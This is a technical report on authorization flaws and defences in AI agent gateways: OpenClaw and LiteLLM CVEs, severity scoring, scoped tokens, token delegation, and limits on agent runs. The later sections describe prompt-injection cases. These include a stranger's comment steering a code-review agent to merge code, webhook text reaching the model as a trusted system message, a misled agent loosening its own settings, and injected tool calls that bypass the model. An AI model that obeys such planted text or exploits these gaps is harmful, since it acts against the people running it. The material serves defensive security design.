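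This flaw is simpler than the five in OpenClaw. The caller didn't need a second route, a synthetic identity or an agent, because the ordinary configuration endpoint had no role check. The flaw shows that OpenClaw isn't the only agent software that treats a valid login as permission to act, but it isn't evidence that OpenClaw's more complicated mechanisms are common elsewhere.

Another LiteLLM flaw more closely matches the OpenClaw one that let a client declare `operator.admin` for itself. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47102* (2026), LiteLLM before 1.83.10 correctly limited users to editing their own accounts but didn't restrict which fields they could change, so a user could set their own role to `proxy_admin`. With AutoGPT's webhook flaw, this gives two of the five mechanisms a clear example outside OpenClaw. The other three seem likely wherever a product combines plugins, chat commands and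 agents with tools, but a handful of advisories is too few to tell how often they occur.

Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs' decoy servers recorded about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative endpoints from 73 addresses. About 1,000 of these went to the configuration endpoint, the first on April 7, the day after CVE-2026-35029 was published. In May, some requests were attempts to read files with the technique the researchers had reproduced. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Zenity Labs' report that attackers were using the CVE to turn low-privilege accounts into full control.

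But the requests overwhelmingly carried either no key or a guessed default master key, and Zenity Labs saw none with a low-privilege key. A caller who guesses the master key is already an administrator and doesn't need the flaw. The attackers were therefore looking for servers with no real authentication and planned to use the configuration endpoint once inside. A decoy server is also unlikely to record the escalation itself, since it normally has no real users whose limited keys an attacker could steal.

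### Why one flaw has three severity ratings

Security databases usually rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a questionnaire about how an attack works and how much damage it does. OpenClaw's maintainers and the security company VulnCheck answered it differently for CVE-2026-42429, the plugin flaw that turned read scope into write. The maintainers' answers are in their GitHub advisory, and those of VulnCheck, which issued the official CVE record, are in *OpenClaw < 2026.4.8* (2026).

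| CVSS 4.0 question | GitHub advisory | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | On the same machine | Anywhere on the network |
| Does the attack depend on special conditions? | Yes | Yes |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | Low | Low |
| How much can the attacker read? | Nothing | A little |
| How much can the attacker change? | A little | A lot |
| Score | 2.0, low | 6.0, medium |

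VulnCheck also gave the flaw 7.1 (high) under the older CVSS 3.1, which has no separate metric for special conditions. An administrator could therefore see the same flaw labeled low, medium or high. NVD's *CVE-2026-42429* (2026) shows VulnCheck's 6.0, but NIST, the agency that runs the database, has not given its own score. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in late April.

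VulnCheck has the better answer to the first question because the request arrives over HTTP through a proxy, and administrators usually set up such proxies to admit people on other machines. The question about changes is harder because the answer depends on the installed plugins. The flaw has no effect if no plugin uses write scope, but a read-only caller might reach a shell if a plugin starts agent runs. CVSS base scores are supposed to assume a reasonable worst case, which also supports VulnCheck's answer.

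The maintainers' best argument is that OpenClaw presents scopes only as "a control-plane guardrail inside one trusted Gateway operator domain". The advisory for CVE-2026-42429 also covers only that trust model. If an installation has one owner, whose devices all have full authority, an attacker gains nothing by turning read access into write access. GitHub similarly says the `/approve` flaw mainly matters where an administrator has deliberately given clients different scopes. A high rating would alarm many owners about an attack that only they could carry out, and could distract them from a flaw that strangers could exploit.

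The best argument for higher ratings is that these flaws break OpenClaw's own rules. The second `/allowlist` report in GitLab's database describes "a missing authorization check inside OpenClaw's own internal scope model" and notes that similar commands already required administrator scope. The report addresses the maintainers' objection without assuming that hostile people share a gateway or proposing a new boundary.

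The risk of stolen credentials strengthens this argument, because a scope can limit the damage from a theft even if no authorized user is hostile. The company's employees may trust one another and still want the wall screen's credential to be nearly harmless, since a visitor might copy it. OpenClaw's advice to use separate gateways doesn't fully solve this problem, because few people would set up a second gateway just for a screen.

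OpenClaw's severity scale can support both positions. OpenClaw rates a verified bypass of a trust boundary as high severity, giving an "authenticated but unauthorized high-impact action" as an example, and rates gaps with no demonstrated bypass as low. The disagreement is therefore about whether the line between two scopes counts as a trust boundary, and OpenClaw's maintainers have not answered that consistently.

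OpenClaw's maintainers have often agreed with the databases on severity. Their advisories rated CVE-2026-22172 and CVE-2026-32916 critical and CVE-2026-35621 high. They scored CVE-2026-35669 at 8.6, while VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.25* (2026) gave it 8.7. They also kept a high rating for the agent-driven configuration flaw, although only the owner could use the tool, because OpenClaw's security model treats the language model as untrusted. Their doubts about high ratings are clearest in GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), an advisory about callers with write scope who could change Telegram settings and scheduled jobs. The maintainers called it a real bug but wrote that "high is too high" and settled on medium. The same page shows a score of 2.3, which is low.

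Several other severity scores are hard to defend. The unpaired-device flaw and CVE-2026-22172 both let someone with the shared secret claim administrator scope, yet GitHub scored the first 5.3 and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.12* (2026) scored the second 9.4. Positive Technologies gave CVE-2026-32051 an 8.7 on the basis that the attacker needs no privileges, although its own summary lists write scope as a requirement. NVD's *CVE-2026-32051* (2026) shows a VulnCheck score that is also 8.7 but is based on low privileges and more damage.

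The choice of CVSS version can also change the severity label. For the `/allowlist` flaw, the GitLab report and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.24* (2026) give the same assessment of the attacker's position, the privileges needed and the damage. On those facts, the flaw scores 6.5 (medium) under version 3.1 and 7.1 (high) under version 4.0. An administrator who patches only flaws labeled high would patch this one or skip it depending on which database they read.

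A better way to set priorities is to compare what a caller can already do with what the flaw adds. The company's developer has write scope and can run shell commands on the host. If those commands run under the gateway's own account, the developer can already edit the allowlist file directly, so CVE-2026-35621 adds little despite its high rating. It adds much more if the commands run in a sandbox or under another account. The wall screen's credential is read-only, so CVE-2026-42429 could add a lot if the company used a trusted proxy and a suitable plugin. GitHub scored that flaw 2.0, but it might be the more urgent of the two for this company.

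### Checking the original caller at the point of action

The gateway should check the original caller's authority at the point where the action happens, and all five mechanisms break this rule. Let c be the person or program that sent the request, a the action, o the object it affects, and G the gateway's record of what it has granted. The gateway should act only if (c, a, o) is in G.

A client that declares its own scopes adds entries to G. A synthetic administrator replaces c with a more powerful caller, as does an agent that uses a tool on its own authority. The `/allowlist` command omitted the test. AutoGPT's endpoint checked c and a but not o, so a user with permission to ping webhooks could ping anyone's.

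To apply the rule, developers have to carry the caller's identity through every internal step, including plugins, chat commands and agent runs. A check at the gateway's entrance still rejects most improper requests, but it runs too early to catch a configuration command inside a chat message. OpenClaw's documentation therefore describes a method's scope as "only the first gate".

The best place for the final check is usually the shared function that makes the change. If the function that saves OpenClaw's configuration required a caller with administrator scope, new chat commands would get the check automatically, and developers couldn't forget to add it, as they did with `/allowlist`. The gateway sometimes changes its own configuration without an outside caller, such as during a repair. Those internal changes need a separate, narrowly defined permission. If they share a general administrator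 identity, any plugin that can use that identity will recreate the problem in CVE-2026-32916.

Scheduled jobs are harder because their creator may have left by the time they run. The gateway can record who created each job and check that person's current permissions every time it starts, so that the job stops working when its creator loses access. If a company wants a job to keep running after its creator's account is closed, an administrator should explicitly take it over.

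The gateway should refuse an action if the caller's identity or scopes have been lost. It should also refuse if the information it receives conflicts, as in the route-inheritance flaw, where a message appeared to come from an outside chat service but carried a gateway client's scopes. The lower scopes were the safer guide to what the caller could do, whichever route the message had taken.

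## Issuing and enforcing scoped tokens

Checking the original caller protects little if the administrator gave that caller too many permissions. If the company loads an administrator's token onto its wall screen, anyone who copies the token will pass the gateway's check and can change the configuration. A scoped token, a credential that carries a limited set of scopes, prevents this only if someone has decided which actions to group together, who holds the token, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

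### Turning a list of actions into scopes

Defining scopes starts with a list of every action a caller can make the gateway take, the object each action affects, and the worst result of misusing it. Two actions belong in the same scope only if everyone who needs one can safely have the other. Starting a run and approving its shell commands need separate scopes, because the person who requests a command should not also approve it. Reading one's own conversations and reading the whole gateway's logs also need separate scopes, because some people should see only their own work.

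A product's developers usually draw these groups, and administrators choose among them. OpenClaw currently offers ten scopes.

| Scope | What it allows | Scopes it includes |
|---|---|---|
| `operator.sessions.read` | Read the sessions visible to the caller | None |
| `operator.sessions.write` | Start and continue one's own work, organize one's own sessions | `sessions.read` |
| `operator.read` | Read status, logs, lists and sessions | `sessions.read` |
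| `operator.talk` | Start, steer and end voice conversations | None |
| `operator.write` | Send messages, invoke tools, relay commands to nodes | `read`, `talk`, both session scopes |
| `operator.approvals` | Approve shell commands and plugin actions | None |
| `operator.questions` | Answer questions that agents put to their operators | None |
| `operator.pairing` | Manage paired devices and nodes | None |
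| `operator.talk.secrets` | Read the voice configuration with its secrets | None |
| `operator.admin` | Change the configuration, install updates, give high-risk approvals | Every operator scope |

In June 2026 OpenClaw's list had only six scopes and lacked the two session scopes, so a person who needed to follow one conversation had to receive a scope that also gave access to the gateway's logs. The wall screen still has no scope that fits it well. It needs only a line of status for each agent, but `operator.read` gives access to the logs and `operator.sessions.read` to the conversations. A small program on the host could hold the read token and send the screen only the status lines.

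Splitting scopes further adds levels of access that administrators have to understand. Ten scopes allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Some are equivalent under the inclusion rules, but 177 different levels of access remain, and few administrators can reason about that many. A handful of named roles is easier to review, and someone can test each one.

One scope should include another only if nobody will ever need the larger without the smaller. Because `operator.write` includes `operator.read`, OpenClaw has no scope for a program that may send general commands but read nothing, such as one that only reports faults. Write scope does not include approvals, which keeps requesting separate from approving. When OpenClaw's developers add a scope without an inclusion rule, only tokens that name that scope or carry admin scope satisfy it, so existing write tokens do not gain the new permission.

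### Tying a token to its holder and setting its lifetime

After pairing, the gateway issues a token for one device in one role, with the scopes someone approved. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* describes a handshake signature that covers the token, the requested scopes, and the gateway's nonce. Anyone who copies the token from a backup therefore also needs the device's private key to use it on a control connection.

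The token still does not identify the person using it, which matters once the company assigns roles to people. When roles are configured, OpenClaw stops issuing reusable device tokens to operators who log in with a verified identity, because someone could use one to get around a role. It also refuses operator connections that present a device token without a verified identity. A trusted proxy or Tailscale, a private-network service, can provide that identity. Machines that act as operators need identities too, so the program behind the wall screen would need its own account at the proxy.

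An expiry limits the damage from an unnoticed theft. If a token lasts for time L and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for L/2 on average and L at most. The average is four hours for an eight-hour token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. The five-minute token needs 288 renewals a day, which software can handle automatically.

Clients usually renew access tokens with a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential. A thief who steals both can keep renewing access for as long as the refresh token lasts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens and requires login servers to replace the refresh tokens of clients that can't keep a secret, such as desktop programs. OpenClaw's rules for device tokens cover replacement and revocation but don't mention expiry. The company should replace those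 tokens on a schedule and remove a device as soon as its owner leaves.

### Computing what a caller may do

A caller's scopes can come from those approved for the device and from the configuration, which may grant more to a verified person. A proxy can cap the scopes of one session through the `x-openclaw-scopes` header, and the person's role may set a ceiling, which can remove scopes but never add any.

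Let D be the device's approved scopes, I the identity grant, C the session cap and R the role ceiling. Write ↓S for the set S together with every scope it includes. The caller's effective authority E is then

E = ↓(D ∪ I) ∩ ↓C ∩ ↓R.

Suppose an intern at the company has a laptop with write scope. The proxy limits sessions from outside the office to read scope, and the intern's role allows the intern only to read and write sessions. The configuration grants the intern nothing extra, so the set I is empty. The intern then connects from home.

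| Step | Scopes as configured | With included scopes |
|---|---|---|
| Device and identity grants, D ∪ I | `write` | `write`, `read`, `talk`, `sessions.write`, `sessions.read` |
| Session cap, C | `read` | `read`, `sessions.read` |
| Left after the cap | | `read`, `sessions.read` |
| Role ceiling, R | `sessions.read`, `sessions.write` | `sessions.read`, `sessions.write` |
| Effective authority, E | | `sessions.read` |

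From home, the intern can read visible sessions but can't start any work, although the role would allow it. In the office, without the cap, the intern would have both session scopes.

Two easy mistakes would give the wrong answer. A program that compared the configured names literally would find no match between `write` and `read` and would lock the intern out. If the program instead checked only whether write scope satisfies a read requirement, the check would pass, and the whole write grant might stay in place.

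The gateway can apply the two intersections in either order, but it must take the union first. Suppose a person's device has read scope, their identity grant is admin, and their role stops at read. The correct result is `read` and `sessions.read`. If the gateway applied the ceiling to the device's scopes and then added the identity grant, the person would become an administrator. Applying the ceiling after the union keeps the result within it, whatever is later added to D or I. A role that lists `operator.admin` doesn't make anyone an administrator without a separate grant.

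The cap is weaker than the ceiling because it depends on a header. OpenClaw grants no scopes if the header is empty, but applies no cap if the header is missing, so a proxy that drops it by mistake removes the cap without causing an error. The proxy should set the header on every request and overwrite any value the client sent. An administrator can check the whole calculation by logging in under each role and reading `hello-ok.auth.scopes`, which lists the scopes the gateway will enforce on that connection.

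### Why a method name is too coarse

After computing E, the gateway must determine which scopes a request needs. The method's name is often not enough, because one method can do both harmless and dangerous things.

| Method | Ordinary request | Request that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| `sessions.create` | Start one's own session: `sessions.write` | Choose the machine on which commands run: `admin` |
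| `sessions.patch` | Rename one's own session: `sessions.write` | Change its sandbox: `admin` |
| `sessions.delete` | Delete an archived session: `write` | Delete any other session: `admin` |
| `node.invoke` | Relay an ordinary command: `write` | List a node's directories or use its browser: `admin` |
| `talk.config` | Read the voice settings: `read` | Include the secrets: `talk.secrets` as well |

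OpenClaw takes a call's parameters into account when deciding which scope `sessions.create` requires. If the method had a single fixed scope, requiring admin would stop everyone else from starting work, while requiring only session writing would let an intern send commands to the build Mac.

This makes the code that reads the parameters part of the security check, so it matters how unclear requests are handled. For `sessions.patch`, a field the gateway does not recognize requires admin scope, which is the safe choice. A malformed `sessions.move` request requires only write scope, so that the method can return an error describing the problem. That is harmless as long as the method rejects every request that the scope check treats as malformed. For session actions added by a plugin, OpenClaw requires write scope if the plugin's author declared none. An author who forgets to declare admin scope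 for a dangerous action therefore opens it to everyone with write scope, and an administrator should check for such omissions before installing the plugin.

### Approvals that cannot exceed the approver

Parameters sometimes point to a record that the gateway has to look up. For example, a call to `device.pair.approve` names a pending request, which lists the scopes the device is requesting. Any caller with `operator.pairing` can call the method, but the approver may grant the requested scopes only if all of them are in the approver's own scope set E.

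Without this rule, pairing scope would be enough to gain admin scope. A developer with write and pairing scopes could request admin from the developer's laptop and then approve the request. The request would be pending because OpenClaw never widens a paired device's access silently. Under the rule, the gateway refuses the developer's approval. The gateway also limits non-administrators who connect with a device token to managing their own device.

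A repair request that lists no scopes can inherit the scopes of the device's existing token. OpenClaw therefore requires an administrator's approval if that token has admin scope. Someone may also lose a role while an upgrade request awaits approval, so the gateway checks the role again before it hands over the new token.

The authority required to approve a node depends on the commands it offers. Pairing scope is enough to approve a node with no commands. Ordinary commands also require write scope, and system commands require admin. The company's build Mac runs system commands, so only the administrator can approve it.

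A non-administrator also can't replace or revoke an operator token broader than their own. This stops the developer from disabling the administrator's access, but it also stops them from revoking or replacing the administrator's token if someone steals the administrator's laptop. The company therefore needs a second administrator or a trusted person who can log in to the host.

The system also needs a way to create its first administrator. OpenClaw's `dashboard` command, run on the gateway's host, issues a short-lived, single-use credential that can give a browser full access without another approval. Login access to that host is therefore as powerful as an administrator's token.

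### Why a shared secret defeats scoping

All the calculations so far depend on identifying the caller, but a shared secret does not distinguish between the callers who hold it. The gateway could give each holder only the scopes that all of them should have, but at the company this would leave the administrator without administrative access. It could instead give each holder every scope that any of them needs, but then the caller who needs the least access would have as much as the one who needs the most.

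OpenClaw takes the second approach on HTTP endpoints that ignore the narrower scopes a caller declares. These include the OpenAI-compatible endpoints, `/tools/invoke`, and the session history endpoint.

Honoring the declared scope would give some protection against honest mistakes, because a buggy reporting script that declared read-only access could not change anything. It would not stop a thief, who could declare a broader scope. By ignoring the declaration, OpenClaw at least avoids suggesting that it is a security boundary, although a developer who has not read the documentation may still believe the script is confined.

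Turning on named roles blocks device tokens that aren't tied to a person, but shared-secret access works as before. If the company's intern found the secret in an old script, they could use it to bypass the role, the cap and the ceiling. The company also can't revoke the secret for just one holder, because changing it locks out all of them.

People and ordinary programs should preferably not hold the secret. Instead, they would all reach the HTTP endpoints through the trusted proxy, which verifies their identity and can pass on narrower scopes for the gateway to enforce. OpenClaw does not apply identity grants or ceilings to a secret's holder, so any secret still in use needs the same protection as the administrator's credential.

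### What revocation has to reach

Suppose someone steals the developer's unlocked laptop while an agent is working for the developer. Revoking the token prevents new logins, but a gateway that checks tokens only during the handshake would keep accepting commands over any connection the laptop still has open. Messages the thief has already queued, a run in progress, and any child runs that run has started could also lead to further actions after the token is revoked.

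When an administrator changes someone's role, OpenClaw immediately closes that person's connections, and the new limits apply when they reconnect. Changing a person's configured scopes also revokes work waiting under the old grant and work passed to other agents, and restoring the scopes later does not revive that work. Otherwise, an administrator who suspended the developer's account on Monday and restored it on Tuesday would also restart whatever the thief had queued.

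OpenClaw limits which AI models a person may use, and its rule for enforcing those limits would also suit scopes in general. The limit follows queued work and child runs, and each piece of work must satisfy both the limit in force when the gateway accepted it and the current one. A run accepted with authority E₀ may therefore use only E₀ ∩ E₁, where E₁ is the person's current authority. Work already under way gains nothing if the person is promoted, but it loses authority immediately if they are demoted.

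Changes to roles and policies do not always take effect immediately. After a role change, runs that the gateway has already admitted normally finish, so the administrator should stop the developer's active runs by hand. If live configuration reload is off, an edited policy has no effect until the gateway applies it. OpenClaw also documents that a run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may continue under another person's valid authority after the first person loses access. This can happen if the run has mixed the first person's instructions with other work and the tools for separating them are unavailable.

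A gateway can revoke only the tokens it issued. If the agent obtained a token for another service during the run, that token keeps working until it expires or the other service rejects it.

### Tokens that travel beyond one gateway

OpenClaw's scopes apply only at its own gateway. Agents also call tool servers and other agents that manage their own permissions, and several specifications cover tokens that must pass between these systems.

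| Design | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's authorization rules | A token that works at one tool server only | A login server that can issue such tokens, and a user to approve wider access |
| OAuth token exchange | A narrower token for each service down the line | A call to the login server for each new token |
| DPoP | A stolen token is useless without the client's key | A fresh signature for every request |
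| Macaroons | The holder can narrow a token without asking anyone | Only someone with the secret key can check it |
| Biscuit | The same, but anyone with a public key can check it | A policy language to learn |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies to tool servers that clients reach over HTTP. When a client requests a token, it has to name the server it will use the token with, and that server must refuse any token issued for a different recipient, or audience. If an intruder takes over a company's ticket server and copies the tokens that agents send it, the company's code server will reject those tokens because their audience is the ticket server. A tool server also must not forward its caller's token to another service, and has to obtain a separate one instead. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 (68%) connected to another service on the user's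 behalf.

If a token is valid but too narrow, the MCP server should return status 403 and list the scopes the operation needs, which may depend on the request's arguments. The client then asks the user to approve a new token with the old scopes plus the missing ones. This lets an agent start with little access, but its access tends only to grow. An agent that edited one file in the morning may still have write access in the evening, when it only needs to read. A misled agent can also trigger a request for more access, and the approval prompt may look routine to the user. Agents that work unattended have no user to ask, and the specification allows them to abandon the request. Authorization is optional in MCP, so an administrator must check that a given server enforces it.

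*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to trade one token for another. An agent presents the user's token to the login server, and can add its own to show who is acting. The server returns a new token for the next service, with fewer scopes and often a short life. In the specification's example, the new token lasts one minute. This would help with the invoice case, where a read-only agent passed work to a finance agent without passing on the restriction. If the finance agent had to pay with a token obtained by exchanging the user's read-only token, the payment service would reject the payment.

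The new token can present the agent as the user (impersonation) or name both of them (delegation). Delegation is the better choice for agents because the service can apply rules to the agent and record its involvement. The token can also list earlier agents in the chain, but services must not base access decisions on them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating such a chain across several exchanges, and proposes some.

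A request for an exchanged token should list few scopes and few services, because a request for two scopes at three services asks for all six combinations, even if the agent needs only two. Revocation is the larger weakness. Jones and colleagues treat the exchange as a single event that creates no lasting link between the tokens, so canceling the developer's original token does not by itself cancel those derived from it. This is tolerable if the derived tokens expire quickly.

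A thief can still use a stolen token within its scopes at the service it was issued for. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, makes this harder by tying the token to a key pair that the client creates. With each request, the client sends a small signed proof containing the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks that the proof was signed with the key tied to the token. OpenClaw's device signature provides a similar check, but once per connection rather than for every request.

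A DPoP proof does not cover the request body, so DPoP relies on HTTPS to prevent tampering with it. A service should also store the identifiers of recent proofs to prevent replay, which is hard when several servers behind one address do not share storage. Someone with access to the client can sign proofs dated in the future and use them later from another machine, unless the service requires a fresh nonce. DPoP also does not protect against hostile code running inside the client. An agent that has read a malicious web page poses much the same problem, because its software will sign any request the model generates.

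Fett and colleagues consider DPoP more robust than limiting tokens to one audience, which they say has proved too cumbersome for many deployments. MCP requires audience checks anyway. Either method stops a dishonest tool server from reusing a token elsewhere, but only DPoP also helps if a token leaks from a log and someone tries it at the server it was meant for. Audience checks require less work from each client, so they are a reasonable minimum, with DPoP added for tokens whose misuse could cause serious damage.

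With ordinary OAuth, only the login server can produce a narrower token. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token that its holder can narrow alone. The service starts with a secret key K and an identifier n, and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, n). To add a restriction c₁, called a caveat, the holder computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁),

and passes on n, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. A second caveat gives s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). The service knows K, so it can repeat the chain, compare the final value and check that every caveat holds. Someone who has only s₂ can add a third caveat but can't remove the second, because that would require s₁ and HMAC does not run backward.

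The developer could add the caveats "read only" and "before 3 p.m." to a token for the company's code and give the result to the reviewing agent. Neither the code service nor a login server has to take part. The caveats restrict the agent only if it never sees the original token, since anyone who holds that token can use its broader permissions.

The main drawback is that checking a macaroon requires K, so every service that can check one can also forge one, as Prakash (2026) notes in *AIP*. This hardly matters with a single service, but it rules out sharing K among services that don't trust each other. The original paper gives examples of caveats that express time limits and limits on a tool's arguments, so Prakash is wrong to argue that caveats can't express these. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) makes the fairer criticism that a caveat is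 just a string of bytes, so developers have to invent their own way to write and test conditions.

Biscuit, which Clever Cloud introduced, replaces the chain of HMACs with public-key signatures and the free-form caveats with rules in a logic language based on Datalog. Any service with the issuer's public key can check a token without being able to forge one. Prakash built a delegation protocol on Biscuit and measured 340 to 380 bytes for each delegation, so a chain of five would add at most 1,900 bytes. Checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a test with several agents and a real language model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Biscuit is therefore fast enough to use, but somebody has to write the rules correctly, and every service has to interpret them the same way.

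Narrowing a token offline also makes it harder to revoke, because the issuer may not know which copies exist. According to Biscuit's documentation, tokens can carry expiration dates, but revoking them requires a record kept outside the tokens. A macaroon can carry a caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation service, but this means contacting that service again.

The company's ticket server accepts a fixed API key that does not identify the caller. An OAuth token limited to that server, with separate scopes for reading and changing tickets, would be a clear improvement. Token exchange becomes worthwhile once the company's agents start passing work to one another. Macaroons and Biscuit would suit the company only if its agents had to delegate to services that share no login server with it, and it has no such services yet.

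## Limiting what a started run can do

Even if its tokens are narrow, the company's reviewing agent has to read text from people who hold no token. Suppose a stranger proposes a change to one of the company's public repositories and adds a comment telling the agent to merge it. The code-hosting service puts the comment in a webhook and signs the request, the proxy verifies the signature, and the gateway starts a run. Every check has worked correctly, because a valid signature authenticates only the service that sent the event, not the person who wrote the comment.

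The agent has to read such comments to do its job. The company must therefore assume that one will eventually mislead the model, and set up the run so that a misled model can do little damage.

### When outside text becomes a system message

An agent's software usually presents some parts of the prompt to the model as more trustworthy than others. OpenClaw has a trusted channel for system events, labeled `System:`. Its wake webhooks leave a notice in the agent's main session. According to OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), versions up to 2026.4.2 put the text of these webhooks into the trusted channel instead of treating it as an untrusted event. The sender needed a valid hook token, so a stranger couldn't exploit the flaw directly. But if a monitoring service quoted a website visitor's text in an outage report, the model would have received that text as a trusted system message. The advisory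 scores the flaw 8.5 out of 10, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.8.

OpenClaw's developers had to correct other cases in which text from a less trusted source reached the model with a more trusted label. Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input* describes how metadata from outside senders became trusted system events until version 2026.4.10. In GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) the text was output from background tasks, and in OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) it was metadata about Slack channels. A safer design would label every event untrusted unless a developer specifically decided otherwise.

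Wake webhooks remain unsuitable for outside text after an upgrade. OpenClaw still trusts their text and passes it to the model without the safety wrapper it puts around the content of other webhooks, so it advises operators to send "only a short notification you control." At the company, the monitoring webhook should produce a fixed sentence such as "The website is down," whatever the error message contains. If the person on call needs the error message, a separate run with few tools can read it.

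### Restricting the code review

The administrator first sets which agent receives the stranger's text. In OpenClaw's *Hooks*, a mapping can send every request on one path to a named agent, and `allowedAgentIds` lists the agents that webhooks may start. The company needs both settings because OpenClaw can fall back to the default agent if a mapping names an agent that doesn't exist. A misspelled name could then send the comment to the main agent, which has a shell. If the main agent isn't on the list, OpenClaw refuses the run. The proxy should forward only the mapped paths, since the general `/hooks/agent` endpoint lets a caller choose any agent on the list.

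Each review should get a fresh session, which is OpenClaw's default. In a persistent session, a comment the agent read on Monday would still be in its history when it reviewed someone else's change on Tuesday.

The sender should not choose the session key either, so `allowRequestSessionKey` stays off. OpenClaw applies the same rule to keys that a mapping builds from the event's contents. If the company built the key from the branch name, whoever named the branch would choose the session. If all reviews shared one fixed key, a long review could make the next request time out, because OpenClaw handles requests with the same key one at a time, even in fresh sessions. It is simplest to let OpenClaw generate a new key for every run.

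OpenClaw then marks the comment as outside data before the model sees it. The marking may help the model ignore instructions in the comment, but it is only text in the prompt, so it doesn't stop an agent that can merge code from doing so.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested a marking technique called spotlighting on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attacks use hostile text to try to divert agents from their tasks. Two models each faced 20 combinations of a task and an attack. Without any defense, neither model carried out the attacker's goal. With spotlighting, one model did so in two of its 20 cases. Twenty cases are too few to show that spotlighting makes attacks more likely to succeed, but the result is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

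Removing tools is the most important restriction, because it holds even when the model is misled. The reviewing agent needs only two tools, one to read the proposed change and one to comment on it. The comment tool should take the change's number from the verified event, so the model can't post elsewhere. The agent shouldn't have a shell, a web browser, or tools for merging code, scheduling jobs or messaging people. It also shouldn't be able to read private code, because a stranger could ask it to quote that code in a public comment.

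Finally, the administrator sets `deliver` to false. Otherwise OpenClaw can announce the result in the agent's main session, which would carry text influenced by the stranger from the fresh session into a lasting one. The setting suppresses only announcements of successful runs. Failed runs still produce an event, and the agent can still send messages if it has a messaging tool, so the administrator has to remove that tool separately.

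Any transform script on this route needs the same protection as the gateway's own code. OpenClaw runs transforms with the gateway's authority, outside the agent's sandbox, and tells administrators not to keep them in workspace skill directories. If an agent could edit a transform, it could run code as the gateway.

Even with these limits, a hostile comment can lead the agent to praise bad code or overlook a flaw, so the company should not count the agent's review as one of the approvals it requires before merging.

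### Authority that follows the run

A restricted agent can still cause harm by persuading a more powerful agent to act for it, much as callers with write scope once used agents to reach tools reserved for the owner. The gateway therefore has to check at every step who originally started the run, as it should for any caller.

A webhook has no person behind it whose permissions the gateway could look up, so the administrator has to define a set of permissions for the route. Call this set W. If the work passes through agents with permissions P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₙ, the last agent should act only with

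A = W ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

Suppose the company lets the reviewing agent ask a release agent about earlier versions. The webhook and the reviewing agent both have the permissions {read code, comment, ask the release agent}, and the release agent has {read code, merge, publish}. While the release agent answers the reviewing agent's question, A contains only "read code", so the gateway blocks any merge. If the release agent used all its own permissions, the stranger's comment could get the change merged.

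OpenClaw does something similar when a person's run starts a child agent. The child keeps that person's current authority and required sandbox, and copying its session or run identifier doesn't give anyone the right to launch a child. OpenClaw also checks the original requester when an agent publishes code through a shared GitHub account, and the account's own permissions don't determine who may request a change. Someone who has only the scope for writing their own sessions can publish ordinary changes through the account. To change a workflow definition, a file that controls which jobs GitHub runs automatically, the original requester must currently have full write scope.

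The gateway must use its own records to identify who started a run. If a tool accepted the starter's name as an argument, the model would fill it in, and hostile text could cause it to enter a false name. OpenClaw follows this rule when an agent asks a person a question during a run. It uses its own record of the run to decide who may answer, and ignores any session or run identifier the caller supplies.

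Scheduled jobs need the same limits. If the reviewing agent could create a job that ran at midnight with the gateway's authority, the stranger's instruction would take effect hours after the review ended. A job created during the review should be limited to the permissions in W. Alternatively, the company can avoid the problem by giving webhook runs no scheduling tool.

This approach doesn't help if the person who started the run already has the authority the attacker wants. If the developer, who is allowed to merge code, asks the main agent to read the same comment, the gateway will allow a merge that the developer never requested.

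### Listing forbidden settings or permitted ones

The same gap exists when the gateway's owner starts the run, so OpenClaw limits the settings an agent can change. Its old list of forbidden settings omitted those for command execution and network security, among others. According to GitHub, a misled agent could also have changed how credentials were forwarded and what limits applied to operators. These changes would have survived a restart, so one successful instruction could have weakened security in every later run.

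OpenClaw's switch to a list of permitted settings matters most when developers forget to update the list. Suppose they add 50 settings in a year, three of which affect security, and nobody reviews whether agents should be able to change them. A list of forbidden settings would let agents change all 50 without an error to alert anyone, whereas a list of permitted settings would block every change. An administrator may then have to change the 47 harmless settings by hand, but anyone inconvenienced by this can ask the developers to extend the list.

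OpenClaw's list of permitted settings includes some prompt and model settings, along with rules about when an agent responds to mentions in a chat. A misled agent may therefore still be able to change how later runs behave, though it can't use this tool to loosen the rules for running commands. Administrators should review changes to the permitted settings too, especially to prompts.

### Tool calls that no model made

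Many controls on agents apply when the model reads a message or decides what to do. A company might filter the prompt, instruct the model to refuse certain requests, or test how often it refuses. None of these controls works if a caller can make the software run a tool without running the model.

In August 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) described a flaw in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for running agents. An authenticated user could send a request whose last message already contained a tool call, and the service could then run the tool as if the model had generated the call. The attacker could use only the tools that the agent's owner had configured. AWS now rejects these requests before they reach the agent, and customers did not have to do anything.

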